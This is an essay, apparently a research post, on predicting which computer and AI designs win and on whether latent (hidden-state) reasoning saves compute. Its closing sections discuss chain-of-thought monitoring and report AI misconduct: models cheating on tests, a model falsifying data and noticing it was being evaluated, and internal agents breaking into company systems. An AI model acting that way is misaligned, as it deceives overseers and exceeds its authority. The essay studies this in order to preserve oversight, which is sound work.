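The one argument based on the installed base was right, but the same reasoning would have failed for DEC's VAX. VAX owners also had programs that ran on no other machine, yet DEC eventually lost most of those customers. The VAX was far slower than comparable RISC machines, whereas Intel's chips had nearly caught up with RISC chips on general programs by 1995. An installed base seems to protect a design that is slightly behind much better than one that is far behind.

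Designs rarely won just because they were easy to understand. FORTRAN is the strongest counterexample, but it also had to be fast to succeed. The CISC designers also backed a winner, but their reason turned out to be wrong.

### Few contests, and famous ones

These rules rest on very little evidence. The eight arguments from gains come from only four contests, and three of the four correct arguments are about mixtures of experts, so those three amount to one success. The comparison with arguments from limits is also weak, because even if all 13 arguments were independent and the kind of argument made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of gains about 32% of the time.

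Famous designs are also more likely to end up in the sample. Suppose 100 new designs show a measured gain and 20 of them win. If historians write about all 20 winners but only 10 of the 80 losers, readers will see 20 successes in 30 cases, or 67%, when the true rate is 20%. Nobody knows the real proportions for computer designs. The sample can also overrepresent failures, because a spectacular failure like Itanium attracts more attention than many chips that sold about as well as expected. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommends balancing sources of information to reduce bias, but most of the cases here come from American records.

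Anyone who scores an old argument already knows how the contest ended, and this can influence which market they choose, how they classify the argument and whether they find its reasoning convincing. If phones replaced PCs as the market for Patterson and Ditzel's argument, arguments from gains would be right five times out of eight instead of four. The ceiling in Clark and colleagues' formula could count as a measured result rather than a limit, since they fitted the formula to small models. That would change the gains row to four out of nine and the limits row to one out of four. Hindsight can also affect the conditions attached to the rules, because it is easy to think of a condition that excuses an exception after seeing it.

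Calling one side the winner can also be misleading, because the outcome may combine both designs. Intel kept a complex instruction set but used simple operations internally, Stockfish kept a hand-written search around its neural network, and American lenders use both scorecards and machine learning. Someone who always forecast a hybrid would have done fairly well at predicting the general form of the outcome, but such a forecast is nearly useless unless it specifies which parts will come from each side.

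### Arthur's model of increasing returns

Good arguments can fail to predict the winner. One explanation from economics is that some technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, an effect called increasing returns to adoption. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting railways use the same gauge.

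*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a contest between two technologies of this kind. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose A or B immediately. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each purchase of a technology makes it more attractive to all later buyers. Suppose each buyer initially values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 7.5, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds 1 to its value. Eight buyers might choose as follows.

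| Buyer | Natural preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7.5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 8.5 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B | 10.5 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | 13 | 9.5 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 14 | 9.5 | A | 3 |
| 8 | B | 12.5 | 12 | A | 4 |

A lead of three buyers settles the market, and it takes nine buyers on average for either A or B to get that far ahead. Here the eighth buyer prefers B but chooses A, and every later buyer will also choose A. If the first three buyers had all preferred B, B would have won, even if the next hundred preferred A.

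An observer who knows all these values but not the order of the buyers can calculate only each technology's chance of winning. From an even start, each has a 50% chance. If A leads by one, A needs a net gain of two to win and B needs four, so A's chance is 4/(4 + 2), or two in three. The simulation guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* prints this ratio the wrong way round, which would make the leader the likely loser.

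The outcome also depends on how much each adopter adds to a technology's attractiveness. If the figure were 0.4 instead of 1, a technology would need a lead of seven buyers to win, and the market would settle after an average of 49 buyers. If each adopter made a technology less attractive, for example by using up a scarce material, the technologies would share the market. They can also share it if the benefits of further adoption run out early enough.

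An earlier version of the work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), lists FORTRAN among technologies that people adopted for good engineering reasons and later found hard to leave. By then, better languages had trouble gaining users because programmers and their tools had adapted to FORTRAN. On this account, the argument for why a design won may not explain its continued use.

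### Were people stuck with the worse technology?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but they doubt that markets often stay with a worse technology when people know of a better one and could afford to switch. They argue that some lasting choices do no harm, and that others look wrong only because of something nobody could have known at the time. They count a choice as a market failure only if people could have corrected it, and they found no convincing case of such a failure.

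Liebowitz and Margolis criticise another of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B becomes better after 30 people have adopted it. If buyers look only at their own immediate benefit, they all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that someone who owned B and knew these figures could pay people to adopt it early and recover the money from later users. They calculate that with 100 eventual adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on this, compared with 1,450 for A's owner.

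One historical example is the contest between two home video formats, Beta and VHS. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. VHS used a larger cassette, and when it went on sale there in the summer of 1977 it could record for four hours, twice as long as Betamax. Buyers cared enough about recording time that VHS was outselling Beta within months, despite Sony's two-year lead. By 1983 Beta's share of the world market was down to 12%.

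This is good evidence against assuming that the leader will stay ahead, but it doesn't refute Arthur's model, in which a lead can disappear until it reaches the critical size. The argument over efficiency also matters less to a forecaster than to an economist, because the winner between two equally good formats would be hard to predict even if nobody made a mistake.

Liebowitz and Margolis also give a simpler reason why old technology survives, which fits the scorecard better than Arthur's model. A firm that already owns a machine compares the cost of running it with the cost of buying, installing and running a new one. Suppose the old machine costs $60 per job to run, and a new one costs $40 per job to run plus $30 per job to buy and install. The firm should keep the old machine even though the new one is cheaper to run, because $60 is less than $70. If the new machine's running cost falls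 to $25, its full cost is $55 and the firm should switch.

This helps explain why analog computers took so long to disappear and why PC owners kept x86. It may also explain why measured gains were a better guide to neural networks. A company training a new model has to pay most of the training cost again whichever design it chooses, so what it spent on the old model gives it little reason to keep the old design. But its chips, software and staff's skills do carry over.

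### How often technology forecasts come true

Larger studies show roughly how well people forecast technology in general. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of experts judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication.

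People who score their own forecasts tend to report better results. The futurist who writes the blog Andy Hinesight rated his and his colleagues' forecasts about 67% accurate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil rated 78% of his own exactly right and only 3% wrong. Kahn and Wiener were predicting different things, so the gap between their results and these doesn't measure how generously these forecasters scored themselves, but an outside panel is still the safer judge.

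In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested whether nine features of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than others, but the reason was not clear from the data. Predicted events were equally likely to happen earlier or later than forecast.

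The last result contrasts with the four dated forecasts from the computer contests, which were all too early. This could be luck, since all four would be early one time in 16 if early and late errors were equally likely. The difference could also be real, because those forecasts came from people promoting a new design or the analysts who followed it, whereas Fye and colleagues studied a much wider range of forecasts.

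An earlier report on the same nine features, from the analytics firm BryceTech, used 2,016 documents to check whether predicted events had happened. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) explains that a forecast had to include a technology, an event and a time frame, and be clear enough to compare with later evidence. A claim that robotics will become more important would fail, since almost anything could confirm it. Of the 27 arguments in the computer contests, 23 would also fail because they gave no date for the outcome.

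The 80% figure for computing is a poor starting point for forecasting a contest between designs. Kahn and Wiener forecast that certain innovations would arrive, and those forecasts could come true whichever design delivered them. A forecaster who says one design will beat another has to be right about that design and also about how its rivals will develop.

### A wager on the transformer

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, two AI researchers, avoided the problem of hindsight by agreeing in advance on a claim and a date for their bet. Under the terms given in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on January 1, 2027, and Rush wins otherwise.

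Rush was interested in S4, a state-space model. This kind of model keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it once per token, so ten times as much text takes only ten times as much work. A transformer's attention step instead compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. But the state-space model's summary has limited room, so the model may lose a detail it needs later.

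In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022), Rush said he expected to lose the bet. People who train very large models have to plan years ahead, so he thought they would avoid major changes even if a better design existed. He also thought the transformer's lead could reinforce itself, because manufacturers would build chips that suited it, making alternatives harder to explore. He bet against the transformer because he wanted to believe that a small laboratory could still invent something radically different.

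No pure state-space model has taken over since then, but hybrids have become important. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, as a state-space model does. The other 24 can look back at all the earlier text. In K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November 2026, those 24 layers select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each new token. GLM-5.3-Flash, another Chinese model, uses linear attention in 34 of its 45 layers, according to 李娜's (2026) *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*.

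Whether these models are "Transformer-like" depends on the definition. The article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* calls K3 a mixture-of-experts transformer. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention to do most of the mixing of information between tokens. It counts linear attention, so K3 would qualify. Without linear attention, only 24 of K3's layers, or 26%, would count as using attention. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* has a broader definition of transformers. It counts a new design as something else only if the design differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, the older designs that also carried a summary from one token to the next.

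According to a commenter on the Manifold page, Rush has settled one borderline case by counting a mixture of experts as a transformer as long as its experts are transformers. Another user asked there about hybrids, and only a trader in the market answered.

With less than a month to go, Frankle will almost certainly win. Rush could win only if a referee excluded hybrids from the definition and a hybrid led on most tasks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that K3.1 Pro, a hybrid, was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3. Their makers publish little about their designs, so one of those models could also be a hybrid. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 19 forecasters have given a very similar claim a 98% chance, on a question that opened in 2024. The Manifold price has stood at 64%. Doubts about the definition could explain part of the gap,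 though both pools of forecasters are small and the figures may date from different times.

Rush's reasons for expecting to lose have held up only partly. Moonshot did make a major change to a very large model, K3, though it first tried the design in a model with 48 billion parameters, about 1/58 the size. The amount of computing that attention needs on long texts was a good argument for change. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites recent proofs that the transformer's worst properties come from its structure and cannot be fixed with better data or more computing. Moonshot dealt with that limit by replacing about three quarters of the attention layers with layers that need less computing.

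## Measuring how much latent reasoning saves

Companies have a reason to adopt latent reasoning if it gives equally good answers for less money, or better answers for the same money. Researchers have measured many of the possible savings, though nearly always in models much smaller than the ones leading companies sell. The results depend heavily on whether the model used for comparison has the same number of parameters, uses the same amount of computation, or both.

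### How much information a token discards

The usual argument for latent reasoning is that it can pass far more information from one step to the next than text can. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits (2¹⁷ = 131,072). DeepSeek-V3's hidden state consists of 7,168 numbers of 16 bits each, which take up 114,688 bits, or about 6,700 times as many. On this view, a model that reasons in text loses almost everything it has worked out each time it writes a token.

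It actually loses much less, because later tokens can still read earlier results from the cache, though only at higher layers, as Wang and colleagues point out. Suppose a 50-layer model reaches a useful result at layer 40. On later tokens, only layers 41 to 50 can read it, so the model can build on it for at most ten more layers, however many tokens follow. If the model writes the result down, it can start again from layer 1. The bottleneck therefore mainly limits how many steps in a row the model can take without writing, and has much less effect on how much it can remember.

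Counting bits also assumes that everything in the hidden state is worth passing on. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) passed a hidden state from each token to the next and varied the layer it came from. A layer below the top worked best, the seventh of eight in one model and the eighth of ten in another. The researchers suggest that the top layer's state is specialised for predicting the next token, which the model is about to receive anyway.

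Their results also show that the number of bits is a poor predictor of the benefit. Adding the full-bandwidth transformer's hidden channel to one of their models improved it by the same amount as training on 18% more text, and their own, more elaborate design was equivalent to 38% more text. These gains are useful but far smaller than a factor of 6,700.

### Coconut, Huginn and Ouro

Coconut gave mixed results. On grade-school mathematics problems, Hao and colleagues' small model got about 34% right using a combined total of eight latent steps and tokens per problem, but 43% right when it wrote out its reasoning in 25 tokens. On a logic test that required searching many possible paths, Coconut scored 97%, compared with 78% for written reasoning, and again used less than a third as many steps. The second result is impressive, but the puzzles were artificial and the base model, GPT-2, was already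 old.

How much Huginn gains from looping also depends on the task. According to Raschka, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, mostly stops rising after about eight loops, while its mathematics and programming scores keep improving with more loops.

Ouro's larger version has 2.6 billion parameters and loops four times. Its developers found it comparable to ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters. But four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion, so its performance is unsurprising. *SMELT* (2026) criticises the evaluations of both Huginn and Ouro for mixing the benefit of looping with that of extra computation. These evaluations show that looping saves memory for weights, but not that it saves computation.

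Extra loops can also greatly increase the computation and memory a model needs. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, calculate the increase for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 20 layers. Running its middle 16 layers eight times takes 6.4 times as much arithmetic per token. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could serve 105 conversations of 4,000 tokens at once with the ordinary model, but only 16 with the looped one, because every loop adds to the cache.

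### Loops as a substitute for written steps

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped model can simulate T steps of a written chain of thought with T loops. A chain of thought is already a kind of loop, because the model runs its layers again after adding each token. A looped model can update its hidden states at many positions in each loop, rather than adding one token at a time.

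The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Its construction also saves no sequential steps, since it replaces a chain of 1,000 tokens with 1,000 loops. To save time, a model would have to reach the answer in fewer steps than the written chain takes.

Small experiments show that training can find good solutions to simple problems. Saunshi and colleagues trained models to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. A model with one layer got none right, a model that looped one layer 12 times got 99.6% right, and a model with 12 separate layers got 100% right.

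They then trained language models with about a billion parameters or fewer on 250 billion tokens. The table compares an ordinary 24-layer model with two looped models that do the same amount of arithmetic. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Mathematics word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
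|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The looped models store fewer facts because they have fewer parameters, but they reason surprisingly well. This is some of the best evidence that looping suits reasoning in particular. The pattern may not be general, since Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models in mathematics or simple reasoning, but their models were probably too small and too briefly trained to settle the question.

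### What a repeated layer is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues measured how a repeated layer compares with a new one. They trained 116 models, some ordinary and others with middle layers that looped two, four or eight times. Every model ran each token through 20 layers in total, so models of the same width did almost the same arithmetic per token, but the looped ones had fewer distinct layers. The results fit the formula

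L = E + A / (N₁ + r^φ × N₂)^α + B / D^β,

where L is the loss, N₁ the number of parameters used once per token, N₂ the number in the repeated block, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. If φ were 1, a repeated layer would be as good as a new one, and if it were 0, repetition would add nothing. The best estimate was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

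The four-loop model has four layers that run once and a block of four that runs four times. Looping multiplies the block's value by 4^0.46 = 1.89, so the block is worth about 7.6 ordinary layers and the whole model about 11.6. If the ordinary 20-layer model has a billion parameters, the looped one has about 410 million and performs like an ordinary model with 580 million (11.6/20 of a billion). But training it takes as much compute as training the billion-parameter model. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

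| Loops | Distinct layers | Layers run per token | Worth in ordinary layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 20 | 9.2 |

The measured losses follow this pattern. With the same training compute, models with two loops had a loss 0.03 to 0.06 nats higher than the ordinary design, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for four loops and 0.09 to 0.12 for eight. Loss is measured in nats, and a gap of 0.06 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 6% less probability. When the researchers trained two models with about 20 times the largest compute budget in the main experiment, the four-loop model's loss was still 0.061 nats higher, so scale alone did not seem to close the gap.

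Better loops might make looped models competitive with ordinary ones. Adding a second parallel path for information between loops, a technique called hyperconnections, raised φ to 0.65, and the two-loop model then matched or beat the ordinary one at some budgets. The comparison is a little unfair because the ordinary model didn't get hyperconnections. Training only through the last few loops, which many teams do to save computation, lowered φ to 0.38. Each loop became less useful, but the loss still improved because the saved computation allowed training on more text.

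### Spending the saved parameters on experts

*SMELT* reaches the opposite conclusion about looping, mainly because it restores the looped model's missing parameters. It compares mixture-of-experts models matched on arithmetic per token, total parameters and cache size. Designers can restore the missing parameters by adding experts, which isn't possible in the dense models of Schwethelm and colleagues.

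One ordinary model in the comparison has 12 layers, hidden states of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped model compared with it runs the middle six layers twice, for 18 layer runs in total. To offset the six extra runs, the designers cut the hidden state to 1,056 numbers. Arithmetic grows roughly with the square of this width, so the looped model does about 1.5 × (1,056/1,280)² = 1.02 times as much as the ordinary one. The narrower layers hold fewer parameters, so the designers raised the number of experts per layer to 288, giving both models about 3.9 billion parameters.

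In larger experiments, with models of up to 54 billion parameters, the looped design had a lower loss at every size. The estimated saving in training compute, based on fitted curves, was 6.8% to 10.0% for a budget of 10²⁰ operations and 14.7% to 18.0% for 10²¹. The looped models also did better on benchmarks than expected from their lower loss, with the largest improvement in programming.

A test on smaller models suggests that the looped model didn't win simply because it was deeper and narrower. With the same budgets, an ordinary model with 18 distinct layers did worse than one with 12, while a model that reached 18 layers by looping did better than both. The larger pool of experts may still explain part of the gain, so the saving should be credited to looping and the extra experts together. This combined comparison is the relevant one for a company that already uses a mixture of experts.

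The exact saving is uncertain. At 10²¹ operations, the 95% intervals have lower ends of 8% or 10% and upper ends of 25% or 28%. Extrapolating to 10²² gives a saving of about 20% to 24%, but two of the three intervals extend down to zero. The largest runs used 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/1,500 of the operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. Fitted curves for mixtures of experts once predicted the wrong direction when extrapolated across a similar gap. If the 15% to 18% saving held for a $1 billion training run, it would be worth $150 million to $180 million.

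Raschka takes the result as proof that looping is worth its computation. That seems right for this particular recipe, which uses two loops. In the small model, the loss fell from 1.945 without looping to 1.926 with two loops, but three loops gave 1.939 and four gave 1.936. Under a fixed budget, designers must make the model narrower for each loop they add, and beyond two loops the narrowing raises the loss more than the extra looping lowers it. *SMELT* lists a related study that matched models by training time on real hardware instead of counting operations. That study also found that looped models did better and that two loops were best.

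### Turning up the loops

A company might hope to train a model with a few loops and then run it with many more on hard problems. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, found that this stops working early. They trained models with various average numbers of loops, ran them with more, and fitted the loss with a curve of the form

L(T) = L∞ + Z × e^(−zT/μ),

where T is the number of loops at the time of use and μ the average number in training. The last term shrinks quickly as T rises, and the loss levels off at L∞ once T is near μ. One of their models with 140 million parameters, trained with an average of eight loops, had a loss of 3.28 with one loop, 2.97 with four and 2.95 with eight. The first three extra loops removed 0.31, and the next four removed only 0.02.

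According to Schwethelm and colleagues, Ouro's developers also reported no gains beyond the number of loops used in training. These findings partly answer Greenblatt's question about whether OpenAI could simply increase the number of loops in Astra. If the reports about Astra's design are correct, OpenAI could add loops, but the model would probably need more training before they helped much.

Looping helps most when a designer can't use a larger model. Prairie and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and divided a computing budget between more loops and more training text. For their 140-million-parameter model, looping led to a slightly lower score than extra text on a set of benchmarks at the smallest budget (7.6 against 7.9), but a higher score at a budget 64 times as large (16.2 against 15.0). The best number of loops rose from 2 to 10.

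By their formula, the best number of loops grows with roughly the 0.4th power of the compute budget, so going from 10 loops to 100 would take another 300-fold increase in compute. A company with that much to spend would normally train a larger model instead. A phone maker might not be able to, because a phone's memory limits the size of the model it can run.

### Adding a hidden channel beside the text

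Designs that pass both the written token and a hidden state to the next step reuse results the model has already calculated, so they add almost no computation per token. Wang and colleagues trained full-bandwidth transformers with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The table gives the models' scores after they had learned to follow instructions.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming (HumanEval) | Programming (MBPP) |
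|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | 68.4 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | 71.0 | 45.4 | 47.2 | 40.6 |
| Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 41.9 |

The full-bandwidth model beat the ordinary model trained on the same text in three of four tests, and in one test it beat the ordinary model trained on 2.5 times as much text. But it used 28% more training compute than the ordinary model trained on the same text, compute that could have gone towards more text or a larger network.

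Xiong and colleagues made a stricter comparison. Their own feedback design used 25% more training compute and did as well as an ordinary model trained on 38% more text, a net advantage of about 10% (1.38/1.25 = 1.10). The full-bandwidth design in the same experiment did as well as an ordinary model trained on 18% more text. If it also used about 25% more compute, it did slightly worse than an ordinary model would have with the same compute.

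*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* finds that, for a fixed model size, how much compute such a design saves depends on the amount of new text per parameter. With 12.5 tokens per parameter and enough compute for an ordinary model to read the text twice, feedback needed 8% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same loss. With 400 tokens per parameter, it needed 44% to 48% less. Developers now typically train ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion parameters on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, well into the range where feedback helps.

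The saving in training disappears, however, if developers can also change the model's size. Feedback made a model perform as if it had 10% to 19% more parameters, but raised the compute needed to train it by 20% to 27%. Training a larger ordinary transformer with the same compute gave a slightly lower loss in every case. Xiong and colleagues likewise found a larger ordinary model about as efficient to train as their design.

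The larger model then costs 20% to 27% more for every token it generates. For a company that serves billions of answers, a feedback model that predicts text slightly worse could therefore still be cheaper overall. The case for this design depends more on the cost of using models than of training them. These estimates come from models with at most 4 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues also hoped hidden feedback would shorten the written reasoning. It often did in the base model, but the effect weakened after instruction training. They suspect the example solutions taught the model to write everything out again, because ordinary models had produced them.

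### Training without a record of hidden thoughts

That setback points to a general lack of good hidden states for models to imitate. Companies can train a model to reason in text because people have written down enormous amounts of reasoning. Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer both learned from text that people or models had written without any hidden channel.

Passing hidden states between tokens also prevents the usual parallel training, because each position can't be computed until the one before it is finished. For an 8,192-token document, an exact calculation would need 8,192 passes in sequence instead of one. The total arithmetic would be similar, but graphics chips are efficient only when they work on many tokens at once, so most of their capacity would go unused unless the company gave them other work.

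Looped models don't have this problem, and feedback designs avoid it by processing the whole text in two or three rounds, as described earlier. But each extra round moves information forward by only one token, so three rounds can teach the model to pass a result along for two tokens but give it no direct training in developing a hidden thought over two hundred.

The experiments are consistent with a short-range benefit. When Wang and colleagues had a model process a prompt several times, most of the improvement came from the first extra round, and later rounds added less and less.

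### Small errors and long loops

Hidden states can also drift. In ordinary generation, each pass starts from a clean token, much as a digital circuit restores its voltages, whereas a model that feeds back hidden states may carry small errors from one pass to the next. Wang and colleagues saw this in a model trained with only one and two rounds of feedback. It worked at first, but its loss became unstable when they ran more rounds than in training. When they used three rounds in 3% of the training batches, the model stayed stable for 1,000 rounds.

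This is encouraging, although they don't know exactly why it works. Their model also still receives a token at every step, which may help keep it on course, while Coconut receives none during its latent steps.

Loops can become unstable during training for a related reason. In Prairie and colleagues' analysis, each loop carries over part of the hidden state and changes the rest. If each loop multiplies the carried-over part by 1.1, that part is 21 times as large after 32 loops and nearly 14,000 times as large after 100. In their experiments, the failed training runs had learned a multiplier of 1 or more. Their design, Parcae, keeps the multiplier below 1, and it trained successfully at learning rates up to five times the highest that worked for a looped model without this constraint. They tested this only with small numbers of loops, and the rest of the calculation inside each loop can still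 cause problems.

### What reinforcement learning changes

The difficulty of training in parallel matters less as companies use more of their computing for reinforcement learning. The model already has to generate its attempts one token at a time in this stage, so passing on a hidden state adds almost no delay. Reinforcement learning also doesn't require examples of good hidden thoughts, because the reward depends on the final answer.

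Whether feedback saves a company money can depend on how it divides its compute between training on existing text and reinforcement learning. Suppose feedback makes training on existing text 25% more expensive but lets the model solve problems with 20% fewer tokens during reinforcement learning. If 90% of the compute goes to existing text, total cost rises to 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.205, an increase of about 20%. If the share is 40%, total cost falls to 0.98. The company breaks even at 44%. The 25% figure comes from Xiong and colleagues, but the 20% reduction in tokens is an assumption, and the evidence that feedback shortens reasoning in finished models is weak.

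The calculation also leaves out some of the computation. After the model generates its attempts, the company has to update the weights, and training systems often need to recalculate how likely the newest version of the model is to write each token. An ordinary transformer can do this for a whole attempt in one parallel pass. With feedback, the system must either replay the attempt token by token or approximate the hidden states.

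Wang and colleagues found that three or four passes gave a close approximation. With three, the model's most likely next token was the same 99.88% of the time. But they had not tested their proposals in reinforcement learning, where small differences can build up over many updates. Reinforcement learning therefore weakens the strongest technical objection to passing hidden states between tokens, but does not remove it.

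### From a few loops to hundreds of steps

The measurements support using a few loops. Two loops can save computation in a mixture of experts, and companies have begun to release models that loop a few times. Nanbeige4.2-3B uses two loops because its developers found that more brought little improvement and slowed training. Xiong and colleagues report that Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, passes each token through its middle layers three times. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a recipe for using more than two loops in mixtures of experts, with models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters.

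Astra may be the first test of looping at the largest scale, but we can't tell from its results how much looping contributed. It reaches a given accuracy with fewer tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, more capable models often write fewer tokens whatever their design. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance. He credits most of Astra's improvement to better training methods and data.

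None of this comes close to replacing a long chain of thought. The largest looped model in *SMELT* has 30 layers and runs 15 of them twice, for a total of 45 layer runs per token. By Arike's count, that is about 225 heavy operations, and his limit is 10,000. Huginn goes further, with 64 loops, but no compute-matched comparison included them. No published compute-matched comparison shows a gain from hundreds of hidden steps.

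A full-bandwidth transformer could pass Arike's limit within a paragraph, but the benefits measured so far seem to come mostly from information that travels only a token or two. A company might therefore adopt such a design to save a few percent and cross the limit almost by accident, while its model still does its long reasoning in text.

Supporters of latent reasoning can reply that hundreds of written steps clearly help, so hundreds of hidden ones should help too once someone learns how to train them. This is plausible, and evidence is lacking partly because few teams have tried. We would learn the most if, after reinforcement learning, a large model that replaces hundreds of written tokens with hidden steps beat an ordinary model given the same total computation.

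## Measuring what readable reasoning is worth and what protects it

A company that moves its models' reasoning into hidden states loses whatever monitors could learn from the written reasoning but not from the models' actions. How much it loses also depends on how long the text would have stayed useful to them, because a model can keep writing out its reasoning while the text becomes less informative.

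### What a monitor learns from the text

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the first model's answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of several theorems, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

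The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest programs gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears none of the honest programs, so it gets 1 × 0 = 0.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Letting the monitor think for longer helped more when it could read the chain of thought. One clear exception was a test of whether models adjust their answers to please the user, where the monitor learned very little from the chain of thought. This fits the medical cases described earlier, in which a single fact could change an answer without appearing in the text.

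Readable reasoning is most useful for detecting subtle misbehaviour. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI points out that a monitor can usually recognise a highly destructive action without reading any reasoning. But a model that does badly on a safety test may be unable to do better or may be holding back, and its actions can look the same in both cases.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI also measured what developers would give up by making a model easier to monitor. It trained a family of models with a hundredfold range in initial training compute, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same problems, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for a long time could often match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. A large model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning within a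 single pass, without writing it out.

Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and writes 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 units in total. If a smaller model uses 2 units per token and needs 8,000 tokens to do as well, it uses 16,000 units, or 60% more. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the small loss of capability from choosing the smaller model when both models get the same amount of computation. In this example, the large model would do slightly better than the small one if it also used 16,000 units.

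These numbers are invented, and the real tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each size of model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and programming, much like the training problems. The researchers also didn't count delay, which matters to a customer waiting for 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000. Even so, they wrote that companies might eventually have to accept the tax to use their models safely in high-stakes settings.

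A less demanding option is to question the model after it has answered, for example by asking whether it used a hint. This adds work only when someone wants a closer look, and it helped most when the model had reasoned only briefly. The monitor gained less when it saw the model's reply without the reasoning behind it, so questioning a model that reasoned in hidden states would probably reveal less too.

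### Debugging, investigations and customers

Developers also read the reasoning to find out whether their tests are working. Before OpenAI released Astra, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put it through a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo would have had much less reason to doubt the low rates of misbehaviour if it couldn't have read this reasoning. It gave those rates little weight, both because of these mentions and because it had only three days for testing.

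Readable reasoning can also help people investigate an incident, because it may show why an agent ran the commands recorded in its log. In 2026 OpenAI's internal agents spent several days working to break into computer systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) cites this and similar incidents in arguing that companies shouldn't make AI more capable if doing so makes it harder to scrutinise.

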